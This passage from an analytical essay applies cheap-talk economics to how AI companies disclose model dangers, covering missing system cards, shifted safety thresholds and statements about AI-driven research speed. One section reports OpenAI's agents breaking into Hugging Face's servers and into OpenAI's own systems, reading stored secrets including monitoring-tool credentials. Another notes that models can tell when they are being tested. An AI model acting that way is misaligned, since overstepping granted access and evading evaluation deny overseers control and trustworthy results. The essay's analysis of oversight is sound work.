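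These gaps may have innocent explanations. Someone who can answer questions about a virus may still be unable to grow one, so a high score on a written test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Thorough elicitation takes time, and publishing details of a biology test could help people who want to do harm. Outsiders could tell these explanations from strategy by comparing the effort a company puts into its danger tests with the effort it puts into the tests whose scores it advertises. If Larch gives its model ten attempts on the tests it advertises but only one on its danger tests, lack of time is a weak explanation for the difference.

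Setting standards before seeing the results would also help. Stein-Perlman notes that when Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7, it dismissed one biology test as too easy to rule out danger. It later reported that its Claude 4 models fell below the threshold on that test, without mentioning its earlier doubts. Anthropic may have had a good reason for this, but it didn't give one.

A statement such as "we found no evidence of dangerous capabilities" can be true and still mislead. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that a company's model is dangerous, and the company uses a test that harmless models always pass. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass should lower readers' estimate to about 9%. If it catches only 20%, a pass should lower it only to about 44%. The company can write the same statement in both cases, so readers need to know how often the test catches dangerous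 models.

Companies often leave out details that readers need to judge an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the testers' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with a proposed reporting standard, and recommended more openness where reporting was limited.

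A company can understate danger without meaning to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that tests of whether models are pursuing the wrong goals are less reliable than companies claim, partly because models can tell when they are being tested. A company that misses a danger this way has made an honest mistake, but one that knows about the weakness and still presents the test as reliable has knowingly understated the danger.

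### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card. According to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, its announcement didn't mention safety. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the missing card appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023, through a G7 code of conduct that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 2 April Google told the reporters that a card was "forthcoming".

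Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model, and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". It published a longer report in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter complaining about the delay and the lack of detail about outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

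Google also called the March release a "preview" and promised a full report once the finished version was available. But anyone who could misuse the finished version could misuse the preview too. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. Google told Kahn and Nolan that it had tested the model before release, but that doesn't show that it had finished every test of dangerous capabilities.

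The dates of the tests would help to settle this. If Google had no results in March, it was hasty but withheld nothing. If it held results back, outsiders would want to know whether it also held back reassuring ones. A company that publishes good results on launch day and bad ones three months later is probably acting strategically, while one that is late with everything is more likely to be disorganised. Google can publish on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model launched.

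OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025, relaying a TechCrunch report). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks, and it published a safety report for them two days after GPT-4.1's release.

This excuse is reasonable if o3 is safe enough to release and GPT-4.1 is weaker at everything dangerous, since a second report would then add little. But a model that does better on "many" benchmarks may do worse on others, and OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks below its safety limits, so without a new report nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded those limits. Independent testers could check the excuse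 by running the same danger tests on GPT-4.1 and o3. OpenAI could have defined "frontier model" before it knew which of its products would need a report.

Other companies fell short around the same time. OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release, and critics said Meta's report on Llama 4 lacked detail. When several companies fall short at once, competition is a more likely cause than one company hiding something. But haste isn't a full excuse, because Google had time before the launch to work out that Gemini led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It had chosen to prepare those results first.

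### Moving the threshold

A company can also avoid declaring a danger by redefining the threshold. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, the same week it released o3. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI stopped assessing models for persuasion, the ability to manipulate people, before release. OpenAI also said it might release a model with a "critical" level of risk if a competitor had already released a similar one.

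Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had linked each capability threshold to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The third version dropped the pause. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. Many readers had nevertheless taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them.

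The rewrite also moved a threshold for AI that can do AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under the new policy, the threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model between the two levels is as dangerous as before, but it would have crossed only the old threshold.

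In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show whether biological risks were low or high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet some of the higher safeguards alone, including protection against the most capable state hackers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

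Karnofsky makes a good argument that the new policy will make Anthropic's reports more honest. He says it is easier to describe a risk truthfully when doing so doesn't trigger unreasonable penalties. The Larch example supports him. If declaring a danger costs Larch $5 million for a published report instead of $150 million, staying silent saves money on average only when the chance of discovery is below 1.25%. But the declaration then no longer forces Larch to do much about the danger. Williams and Freund came to see the change as better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They stress that Anthropic didn't lower its existing safeguards, but complain that it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

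Anthropic announced the rewrite openly, which counts against the idea that it was trying to hide a danger. But by its own account, its reasons were partly strategic. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that Anthropic had no plausible way to meet the matching safeguards in that time without a pause or something close to one. Outsiders could check whether the new thresholds hide anything by asking Anthropic to report how each new model would have fared under the old ones, and by comparing the dates of policy changes with the dates of test results. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026. It would be suspicious if any threshold was redefined just after a model came close to crossing it.

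### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives most of the dates:

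- **8 July:** The main part of the attack began. It peaked between 11 and 13 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
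- **21 July:** OpenAI said so publicly.

By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had already worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack from start to finish. OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

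The innocent explanation for the delay is that OpenAI didn't know. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same attack, and it went public the next day. A company trying to hide its role would be unlikely to ask the victim to cancel the stolen credentials.

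OpenAI's conduct in the weeks before the attack is harder to excuse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Its internal messages would show whether anyone understood those signals at the time. The delay would count as deflation if staff had recognised an escape and said nothing, but as a monitoring failure if they had missed it.

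But an AI company can also benefit from poor monitoring. Deflation depends on what a company knows, so a company that never looks for trouble has little evidence to understate. Larch could choose short tests and light monitoring, then truthfully say that it knew of no problem. To distinguish this from carelessness, outsiders would need to know what Larch did after the first sign of a problem. If it cut back on testing or told staff to stop looking, its ignorance was probably deliberate.

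OpenAI's first public accounts also gave little detail. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the two companies' disclosures on 29 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside an independent review by METR. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the review found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, not the one or two that people had first believed. OpenAI may have needed the month to reconstruct what happened, and describing a security hole before closing it could help other attackers. These are better reasons for delaying the details than for omitting them permanently.

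### What the largest companies leave out

A company can also understate danger by not mentioning it. For *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They counted a risk as acknowledged if the company recognised that it existed or was relevant, even if the company described no response. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none.

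These figures are weak evidence about AI developers, because only 13 of the top 100 companies build general-purpose AI. The sample also leaves out several leading developers that were not publicly traded in December 2025, when the researchers drew it up. A mining company that doesn't mention AI risks may have little to report. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a company can also recognise and manage a risk without disclosing it.

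Eleven of the 13 developers acknowledged that AI can discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of the people who build or use it. None of the 100 companies acknowledged the risk that competition leads developers to neglect safety. Across all 24 risks, the researchers found no correlation between how severe experts judged a risk to be and how many companies mentioned it.

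Developers may mention discrimination more often than misalignment because laws already cover it and customers ask about it. Many may also have no evidence that their own models are misaligned. Saeri and colleagues recommend asking every company about a standard set of risks, plus others suited to its industry and role. A developer that left the misalignment question blank would then have to explain why. Today, when a developer doesn't mention misalignment, nobody can tell whether it dismissed the risk or never considered it.

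### Why outsiders find too little deflation

Outsiders are more likely to investigate a prominent claim than an omission. When a company announces that its model can break into networks, security researchers want to test the model and journalists want to know what they find, but few people notice when a company leaves a test out of a 200-page report.

Suppose AI companies overstate the dangers of their models 20 times in a year and understate them 20 times. Outsiders investigate 80% of the overstatements and 10% of the understatements, and they prove the fault in half the cases they investigate. They will expose eight overstatements and one understatement. A reader who counted the exposed cases would wrongly conclude that companies overstate danger eight times as often as they understate it.

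The known cases of possible understatement came to light because outsiders had a way to notice them. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim. Critics noticed Google's missing model card because Google had promised to publish one. Other researchers found the weakness in Meta's hacking tests because they could rerun them. An unreported danger that harmed nobody, broke no promise and left nothing for outsiders to test would probably stay hidden. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. That timing suggests that one public case can lead companies to disclose others, either because they start checking their records or because they expect someone else to check.

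Understatement is generally harder to expose than exaggeration, but the difference is smaller for released models, because millions of people use them and some will discover abilities that the maker failed to report. When a company withholds a model, exaggeration may be just as hard to expose. Understatement is hardest to detect in models that a company uses only internally, since the public may not know they exist.

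## When an unproven statement can be believed

Outsiders who can't test a company's statement about danger may still have reason to believe it if they know what the company would gain or lose by lying. Economists have worked out when even cheap talk can be believed.

An executive's warning in an interview commits the company to almost nothing. A threshold designation is more credible because it obliges the company to add safeguards whether or not anyone believes it. A statement in a system card falls between the two, because California law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcing the law requires someone to show that a statement is false.

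### One audience

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of Sally, who applies to an employer with a demanding job and an easy one to fill. The employer doesn't know how able she is. If Sally would want the demanding job only if she were able to do it well, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will say she is able whether or not it's true, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. Investors likewise learn nothing when a company says its model is powerful, if the company talks only to them and always wants them to think so.

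Many speakers want to exaggerate only a little. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that such speakers can still convey some information if they speak imprecisely. Suppose the danger of Larch's model is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100, and Larch wants investors to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If Larch announced exact figures, it would add 10 points. Investors would learn to subtract 10, Larch would then add 20, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

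Two vague words work better. Suppose everyone understands "low" to mean 0 to 30 and "high" to mean 30 to 100. Investors who hear "low" expect a danger of 15, and those who hear "high" expect 65. If the true level is 20, Larch would like investors to believe 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, Larch does best by truthfully saying "low". At a true level of exactly 30, it would like them to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Above that level, it prefers to say "high". Larch therefore never gains by using the wrong word. But if it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, two words would not work either, because wherever the cutoff was set, Larch would say "high" at some levels below it.

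A company that calls a danger "high" without a figure may therefore be giving as much detail as its audience could believe, rather than being evasive.

Farrell and Rabin warn that even when a speaker has every reason to be honest, there is always another equilibrium in which the audience ignores everything it hears, so the speaker has no reason to choose its words carefully. They consider this unrealistic for people who share a language. Most listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

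### Adding a second audience

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked what changes when two audiences hear the same words. In their model, the world is in one of two states, and only the speaker knows which. After hearing the speaker, each audience chooses between two actions, and its best choice depends on the state. The speaker's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two audiences.

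Let v1 be what the speaker gains in state 1 when the first audience believes the truth instead of the opposite, and let v2 be the same gain in state 2. Let w1 and w2 be the corresponding gains from the second audience. A negative number means that the speaker would rather have that audience believe a lie. In private, the first audience can trust the speaker only if neither v1 nor v2 is negative, and the second audience can do so only if neither w1 nor w2 is. In public, the speaker can't tell the two audiences different things, so only the sums matter. An honest equilibrium exists if and only if:

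- v1 + w1 ≥ 0, which makes the truth worth telling in state 1
- v2 + w2 ≥ 0, which makes it worth telling in state 2

This framework applies to an AI company, such as Larch, that faces both investors and regulators. Larch's model is either dangerous or ordinary. Larch gains an amount I if investors believe the model is dangerous, and loses an amount C if regulators believe it. If the model is dangerous, Larch gains I and loses C by telling the truth, so it does so only if I ≥ C. If the model is ordinary, Larch gives up I and avoids losing C by telling the truth, so it does so only if C ≥ I. I and C can have different values in the two cases. If they have the same values, both conditions hold only when I = C.

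Suppose that I is $10 million and C is $6 million when the model is dangerous, and that I is $3 million and C is $5 million when it is ordinary. In a private meeting with investors, Larch would call an ordinary model dangerous to gain $3 million. In a private meeting with regulators, it would call a dangerous model ordinary to save $6 million. Neither audience could therefore believe what Larch said in private. In public, calling an ordinary model dangerous would gain $3 million from investors but cost $5 million through regulators, and calling a dangerous model ordinary would save $6 million but give up $10 million from investors. Either lie would lose money, so Larch would tell the truth in public and both audiences could believe it.

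This honesty depends on how much regulators can cost the company:

| C if dangerous / if ordinary ($ million) | Net gain from saying "dangerous" if it is | Net gain from saying "dangerous" if it isn't | What companies say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 5 | 4 | −2 | The truth |
| 1 / 1 | 9 | 2 | Always "dangerous" |
| 12 / 15 | −2 | −12 | Always "ordinary" |

Every company warns of danger when regulators are weak, and every company offers reassurance when they are harsh. Both are pooling equilibria, meaning that companies say the same thing whatever their models are like, so careful audiences learn nothing about the model. Whether a warning is informative can therefore depend on the government. A warning deserves less weight when rules are loose and investors are eager than when the company expects the warning to do it serious harm.

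### Why the stakes might depend on the truth

If I and C were the same in both states, honesty would require both I ≥ C and C ≥ I, so they would have to be equal. Even then, Larch would have no reason to prefer honesty, because it would earn the same by lying. The argument for believing public statements therefore depends on I or C differing between the two states.

A company may gain more from investors' belief that its model is powerful when that belief is correct. A strong model keeps earning money after its launch, while customers soon discover an ordinary model's limits and investors' enthusiasm fades. But a company about to sell shares may get the money before anyone finds out that its model is ordinary. Suppose Larch can gain $10 million from investors even if its model is ordinary, while regulators would still cost it only $5 million. Larch then gains $5 million by calling an ordinary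 model dangerous, so the honest equilibrium disappears. Warnings made just before a share sale therefore deserve more caution, unless the company and its staff will keep most of their shares.

The cost of regulation can also depend on how dangerous the AI model really is, though the direction is harder to predict. A company with a dangerous model may already need filters to protect itself from lawsuits, so an order to install them would cost it little, while a company with an ordinary model would be paying for filters it doesn't need. But a delay probably costs more when the model is strong, because each month of lost sales is worth more. This gives the company with the dangerous model a larger reason to hide the danger. Nobody has published estimates of I and C for a real AI company, so the theoretical model shows what would make a statement believable but not whether any particular statement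 meets that standard.

A speaker's stakes can depend on the truth even when the statement itself carries no penalty. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate the distinction with an example from accounting. A company that reports high profits may impress investors, but it also pays more tax, and the tax depends on the reported figure regardless of what the tax office believes. The report is therefore more than cheap talk. A danger claim is also more than cheap talk if the company would be fined for making it falsely, or if staging it takes considerable effort.

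### Discipline and subversion

Farrell and Gibbons call Larch's situation mutual discipline, because neither audience could trust what the company told it in private, but each keeps the company honest with the other. A regulator would learn less from a confidential meeting with Larch than from making it repeat its statement in front of its investors.

In one-sided discipline, a speaker would be honest with one audience in private and mislead another, but is honest with both when it addresses them together. Suppose Larch sells to security firms that need to know how good its model is at finding flaws. Misleading them in either direction would lose Larch $8 million in business, while convincing regulators that the model is ordinary would save it $3 million. If Larch spoke to regulators alone, it would always call the model ordinary. In public, lying about a dangerous model would save $3 million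 but lose $8 million, so Larch tells regulators the truth.

If the cost of regulation rises to $12 million, Larch would rather lose the $8 million in business than admit in public that its model is dangerous. The security firms therefore learn nothing from a public statement, although they could have learned the truth in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and compare it to letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the writer knows the subject will read them. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein studied a related case in which the second listener is a rival firm and the signals cost money.

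Subversion is a reason to be careful with rules that make companies publish everything. A company that would speak frankly to a security firm in private may say something bland if it knows that regulators will also read the statement. But if telling the truth is in the company's interest with each audience separately, it is also in its interest with both together.

### When a company prefers to say nothing clear

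Larch could be honest in public, but it may not want to speak. Suppose everyone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is dangerous. Investors will pay for a stake if they think the chance is above 30%, while regulators act only if they think it is above 70%. If Larch stays vague, the estimate remains at 50%, so investors pay and regulators do nothing. With the original figures, a dangerous model earns Larch $10 million if it stays vague but only $4 million if it is honest. An ordinary model earns it $3 million if it stays vague and nothing if it is honest, so Larch prefers to stay vague in both cases.

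Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If neither employee knows, both may stay, hoping to get it. If the boss announces the winner, the loser leaves, so a boss who wants to keep both says nothing. A company can similarly benefit from keeping investors hopeful and regulators unsure.

Regulators could change this by acting on weaker suspicions. If they also acted at 30%, a vague company would face the costs of regulation, and Larch would lose $2 million overall by staying vague about an ordinary model. It would then have a reason to say that the model is ordinary. To show why the public should believe this, it could point out that if the model were dangerous, persuading everyone that it was ordinary would lose Larch the $4 million it could otherwise make. Farrell and Gibbons argue that listeners should believe such a statement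 because the speaker gains by making it only if it is true.

### Testing the theory on students

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested these predictions on 48 students at Princeton University. In each round a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to a sender, who sent the message "heads" or "tails". The receiver saw the message but not the coin, and chose between two actions. Both players knew the payoffs, which in some games gave the sender a reason to mislead.

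The students played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which one sender sent the same message to two receivers. Each three-player game combined two of the two-player games, so Battaglini and Makarov could compare how people behaved with one receiver and with two. The computer changed the groups and roles after every round, which gave players little chance to build a reputation.

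Theory predicts that messages will be true half the time, as random guesses would be, if nobody can believe the sender, and always true if the sender has a reason to be honest.

| Situation | True messages in private, to each receiver | True messages in public | Theory for public messages | Receivers who acted on the public message (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97%, 96% | 100% | 100% | 98%, 97% |
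| One-sided discipline | 96%, 72% | 92% | 100% | 97%, 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43%, 63% | 94% | 100% | 95%, 92% |
| Subversion | 97%, 72% | 80% | 50% | 22%, 69% |
| No communication | 72%, 63% | 56% | 50% | 55%, 70% |

The mutual discipline result is the most encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on public statements. Senders told the truth about half the time in private and almost always in public, although nobody checked their messages or punished lies. In all five situations, senders responded to the second audience as the theory predicts.

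Subversion was weaker than predicted because senders still told the truth 80% of the time when they had good reason not to. Some people seem to dislike lying, and an AI company's staff may too. But the students sent their messages alone, whereas a company's legal department may edit its statements.

Receivers made more mistakes, in both directions. In the private versions of the mutual discipline games, they acted on the message 81% and 85% of the time, even though the messages were little better than guesses. Many believed the messages despite knowing the payoffs, contrary to the theory that exaggeration shouldn't deceive anyone who understands the speaker's motives.

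In one-sided discipline, players made the opposite mistake. The second receiver, who had a direct conflict with the sender, acted on the message only 17% of the time, although 92% of the messages were true. These players would have done better by ignoring the message and guessing. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that they looked only at their own conflict with the sender and forgot that the other receiver gave the sender a reason to be honest. A regulator could make the same mistake by dismissing a company's warning because the company has reasons to mislead regulators, without asking whether a false warning would drive away its customers.

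Players improved with practice, especially in the situations they found hardest, but they saw the true result after every round. Regulators may wait years to learn whether a warning was accurate, and they can only guess at the company's payoffs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how senders respond to incentives than of how well the public will judge AI companies.

### Two statements about the speed of research

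In September 2026 Anthropic made two public statements about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The speedup matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could make progress too fast for people to control. It also suggests to investors that Anthropic may pull ahead of its rivals.

The first statement came on 17 September in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, but it doesn't yet do any of the measured work without people.

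Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reported that the company's own data showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", meaning that AI had not yet doubled the speed of development for any lasting period. It added that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

These statements are compatible because the share of work that AI leads is different from how much faster the whole project goes. If a research project takes 100 days and Claude instantly finishes 26 days' worth of tasks, the other 74 days remain, so the project goes only 100 ÷ 74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This is simplified, because Anthropic's index measures shares of work, not days. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work. If it cuts the 26 days to 6.5 and makes another 64 days of work go 1.3 times as fast,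 while the last 10 days don't change, the project takes about 66 days. That is about 1.5 times as fast, still well short of double.

Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts limit the whole, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this had already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, similarly argued that faster coding has limited benefits when other research tasks remain slow, though he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

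The system card's wording also matters, because an acceleration counted as a doubling only if it lasted and was caused by AI rather than, for example, more computing power. A lasting speed-up of 1.9 times wouldn't count. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A reader who remembered only that research speed had not doubled could easily miss that speed-up.

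### Why readers came away with different messages

Ghaffary told Bloomberg's readers in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the index was the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. Someone checking whether Anthropic had to take further precautions would have read the system card and found that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. For customers, Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which began with the model's performance and its price, which was 40% lower than its predecessor's on typical work.

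The theory of mutual discipline assumes that both audiences hear the same message. All three documents were public, but each audience may have read only the one written for it. If Larch had a dangerous model, and its investors read only an exciting figure while its regulators read only a reassuring one, it could collect the full $10 million from investors without losing $6 million to regulators. Its public statements would then work like two private conversations, and neither audience would deter Larch from misleading the other.

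There is no evidence that Anthropic planned its September statements this way, and the audiences overlap more than the example suggests. The company presented the index as information for the public and governments while its chief executive was calling for slower AI development. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky.

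The two statements also don't fit either of the uninformative outcomes in the theory. A company that always warned of danger would have announced that it had crossed the threshold, and one that always reassured people would have had little reason to publish the 26% figure. But a company that told each audience what it wanted to hear might have published both an alarming statement and a calming one. To rule that out, outsiders need to check whether the statements were accurate.

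### What outsiders could check

When Anthropic published the statements, outsiders could check very little. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had acknowledged that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. The system card reported that external testing was "consistent with" its conclusion about research speed. METR, one of the outside groups that tested Opus 5.5, explained that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds (METR, 2026). It had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before both sides approved the text.

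In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

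METR's longer investigation, published in November, came much closer to testing the September statements. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's very uncertain estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is below Anthropic's threshold of 2, but a doubling caused by AI is well within the uncertainty.

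Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi. Whether it had depends partly on which period counts as normal. Anthropic's policy compares progress with the pace between 2018 and 2024, while METR used March 2024 to October 2025. METR also warned that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was.

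The disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic understated the danger in September. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic reported in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, because METR counted several models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one of these models in July and another in August or September. Whether the Opus 5.5 card fairly described Anthropic's evidence depends on whether the company had results from those models by 22 September and, if so, whether it included them in its calculations.

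METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't settle this for the public because of Anthropic's redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promising to publish the company's own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

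Anthropic could also make its next statement harder to misread by stating its estimate of the speed-up, the uncertainty around it and the threshold in one sentence, and repeating that sentence in its system card, launch announcement and investor reports.

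## Exaggeration that audiences already discount

An audience that knows how much a company exaggerates can subtract that amount and arrive at the truth. The company may still have to keep exaggerating, because if it stopped while the audience was still subtracting, it would look worse than it really is.

### Managers who cannot stop

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed how this happens with company earnings. In its model, shareholders use this year's earnings to predict future ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's without shareholders seeing it, for instance by spending less on client service. The more earnings managers shift forward this way, the more each extra dollar costs the company later.

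Suppose a company really earned $100 million, and shareholders expect managers to add $10 million to earnings. If managers report $110 million, shareholders subtract the $10 million and the share price ends up right. If managers add nothing and report $100 million, shareholders take the real figure to be $90 million. Managers therefore add the $10 million, even though the only lasting effect is damage to the company.

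Economists call this signal-jamming. Senders keep up a costly exaggeration that the audience expects and discounts, because any sender who stopped would do worse. Stein compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. The best outcome would be honest reports and shareholders who trust them, but managers would then gain by inflating the reports.

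The pressure on managers grows when they plan to sell more of their stock soon, and when shareholders rely more heavily on current earnings to predict future ones. Suppose investors want a 10% annual return, managers will sell 10% of their shares this year, and each extra dollar of earnings leads shareholders to expect 50 cents more in every future year. By Stein's formula, these managers would give up as much as $1.83 of next year's earnings for an extra dollar today. Managers who planned to keep all their shares would give up at most $1.10. Stein concludes by rejecting the argument that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying."

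### The same trap for statements about danger

A simplified version of this model applies to AI companies. Let x be the true danger of Larch's model, measured in points on a scale with no upper limit. Larch states x + b, where b is its bias. Misstating the danger costs Larch kb²/2, because staff must stage misleading tests and defend them to sceptics. This cost is small for a slight exaggeration but rises steeply as b grows. Each point of danger that people believe in is worth λ (lambda) to Larch, where λ is its gain from investors and buyers minus its loss through regulators and cautious customers.

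Readers subtract the bias they expect, and Larch can't change that expectation with a single statement. Each extra point of exaggeration therefore raises their estimate of the danger by one point, which earns Larch λ but adds about kb to the cost. Larch exaggerates until the added cost equals the gain, so its bias is b = λ/k.

Suppose each point of believed danger gains Larch $6 million from investors and buyers and costs it $2 million through regulators and cautious customers. Then λ is 4, and if k is 2, the bias is +2. The table shows what Larch would earn from different exaggerations if its model's true danger were 50 and readers always subtracted 2, compared with what it would earn if readers believed the truth.

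| Exaggeration | Larch states | Readers believe | Gain or loss from belief ($ million) | Cost of exaggerating ($ million) | Net ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 48 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| 1 | 51 | 49 | −4 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 52 | 50 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 3 | 53 | 51 | +4 | 9 | −5 |

Larch does best by exaggerating by 2 points, although this costs $4 million and misleads nobody, because readers subtract 2 points from whatever it claims. If it told the truth, they would think its model 2 points less dangerous than it is, and therefore less capable. Larch would save the $4 million but lose $8 million from investors and buyers, net of its savings on regulation.

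In this example, companies still have an incentive to exaggerate, but the exaggeration deceives nobody and no information is lost. The first section described a pooling equilibrium in which every company called its model "dangerous" and investors learned nothing. Here, companies with more dangerous models still state higher numbers, so readers can infer the true level of danger from the number stated. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) proved a more general version of this result in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*. If lying has a cost and the scale has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the sender inflates every statement and careful readers still learn exactly what the sender knows.

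### How the bias changes direction

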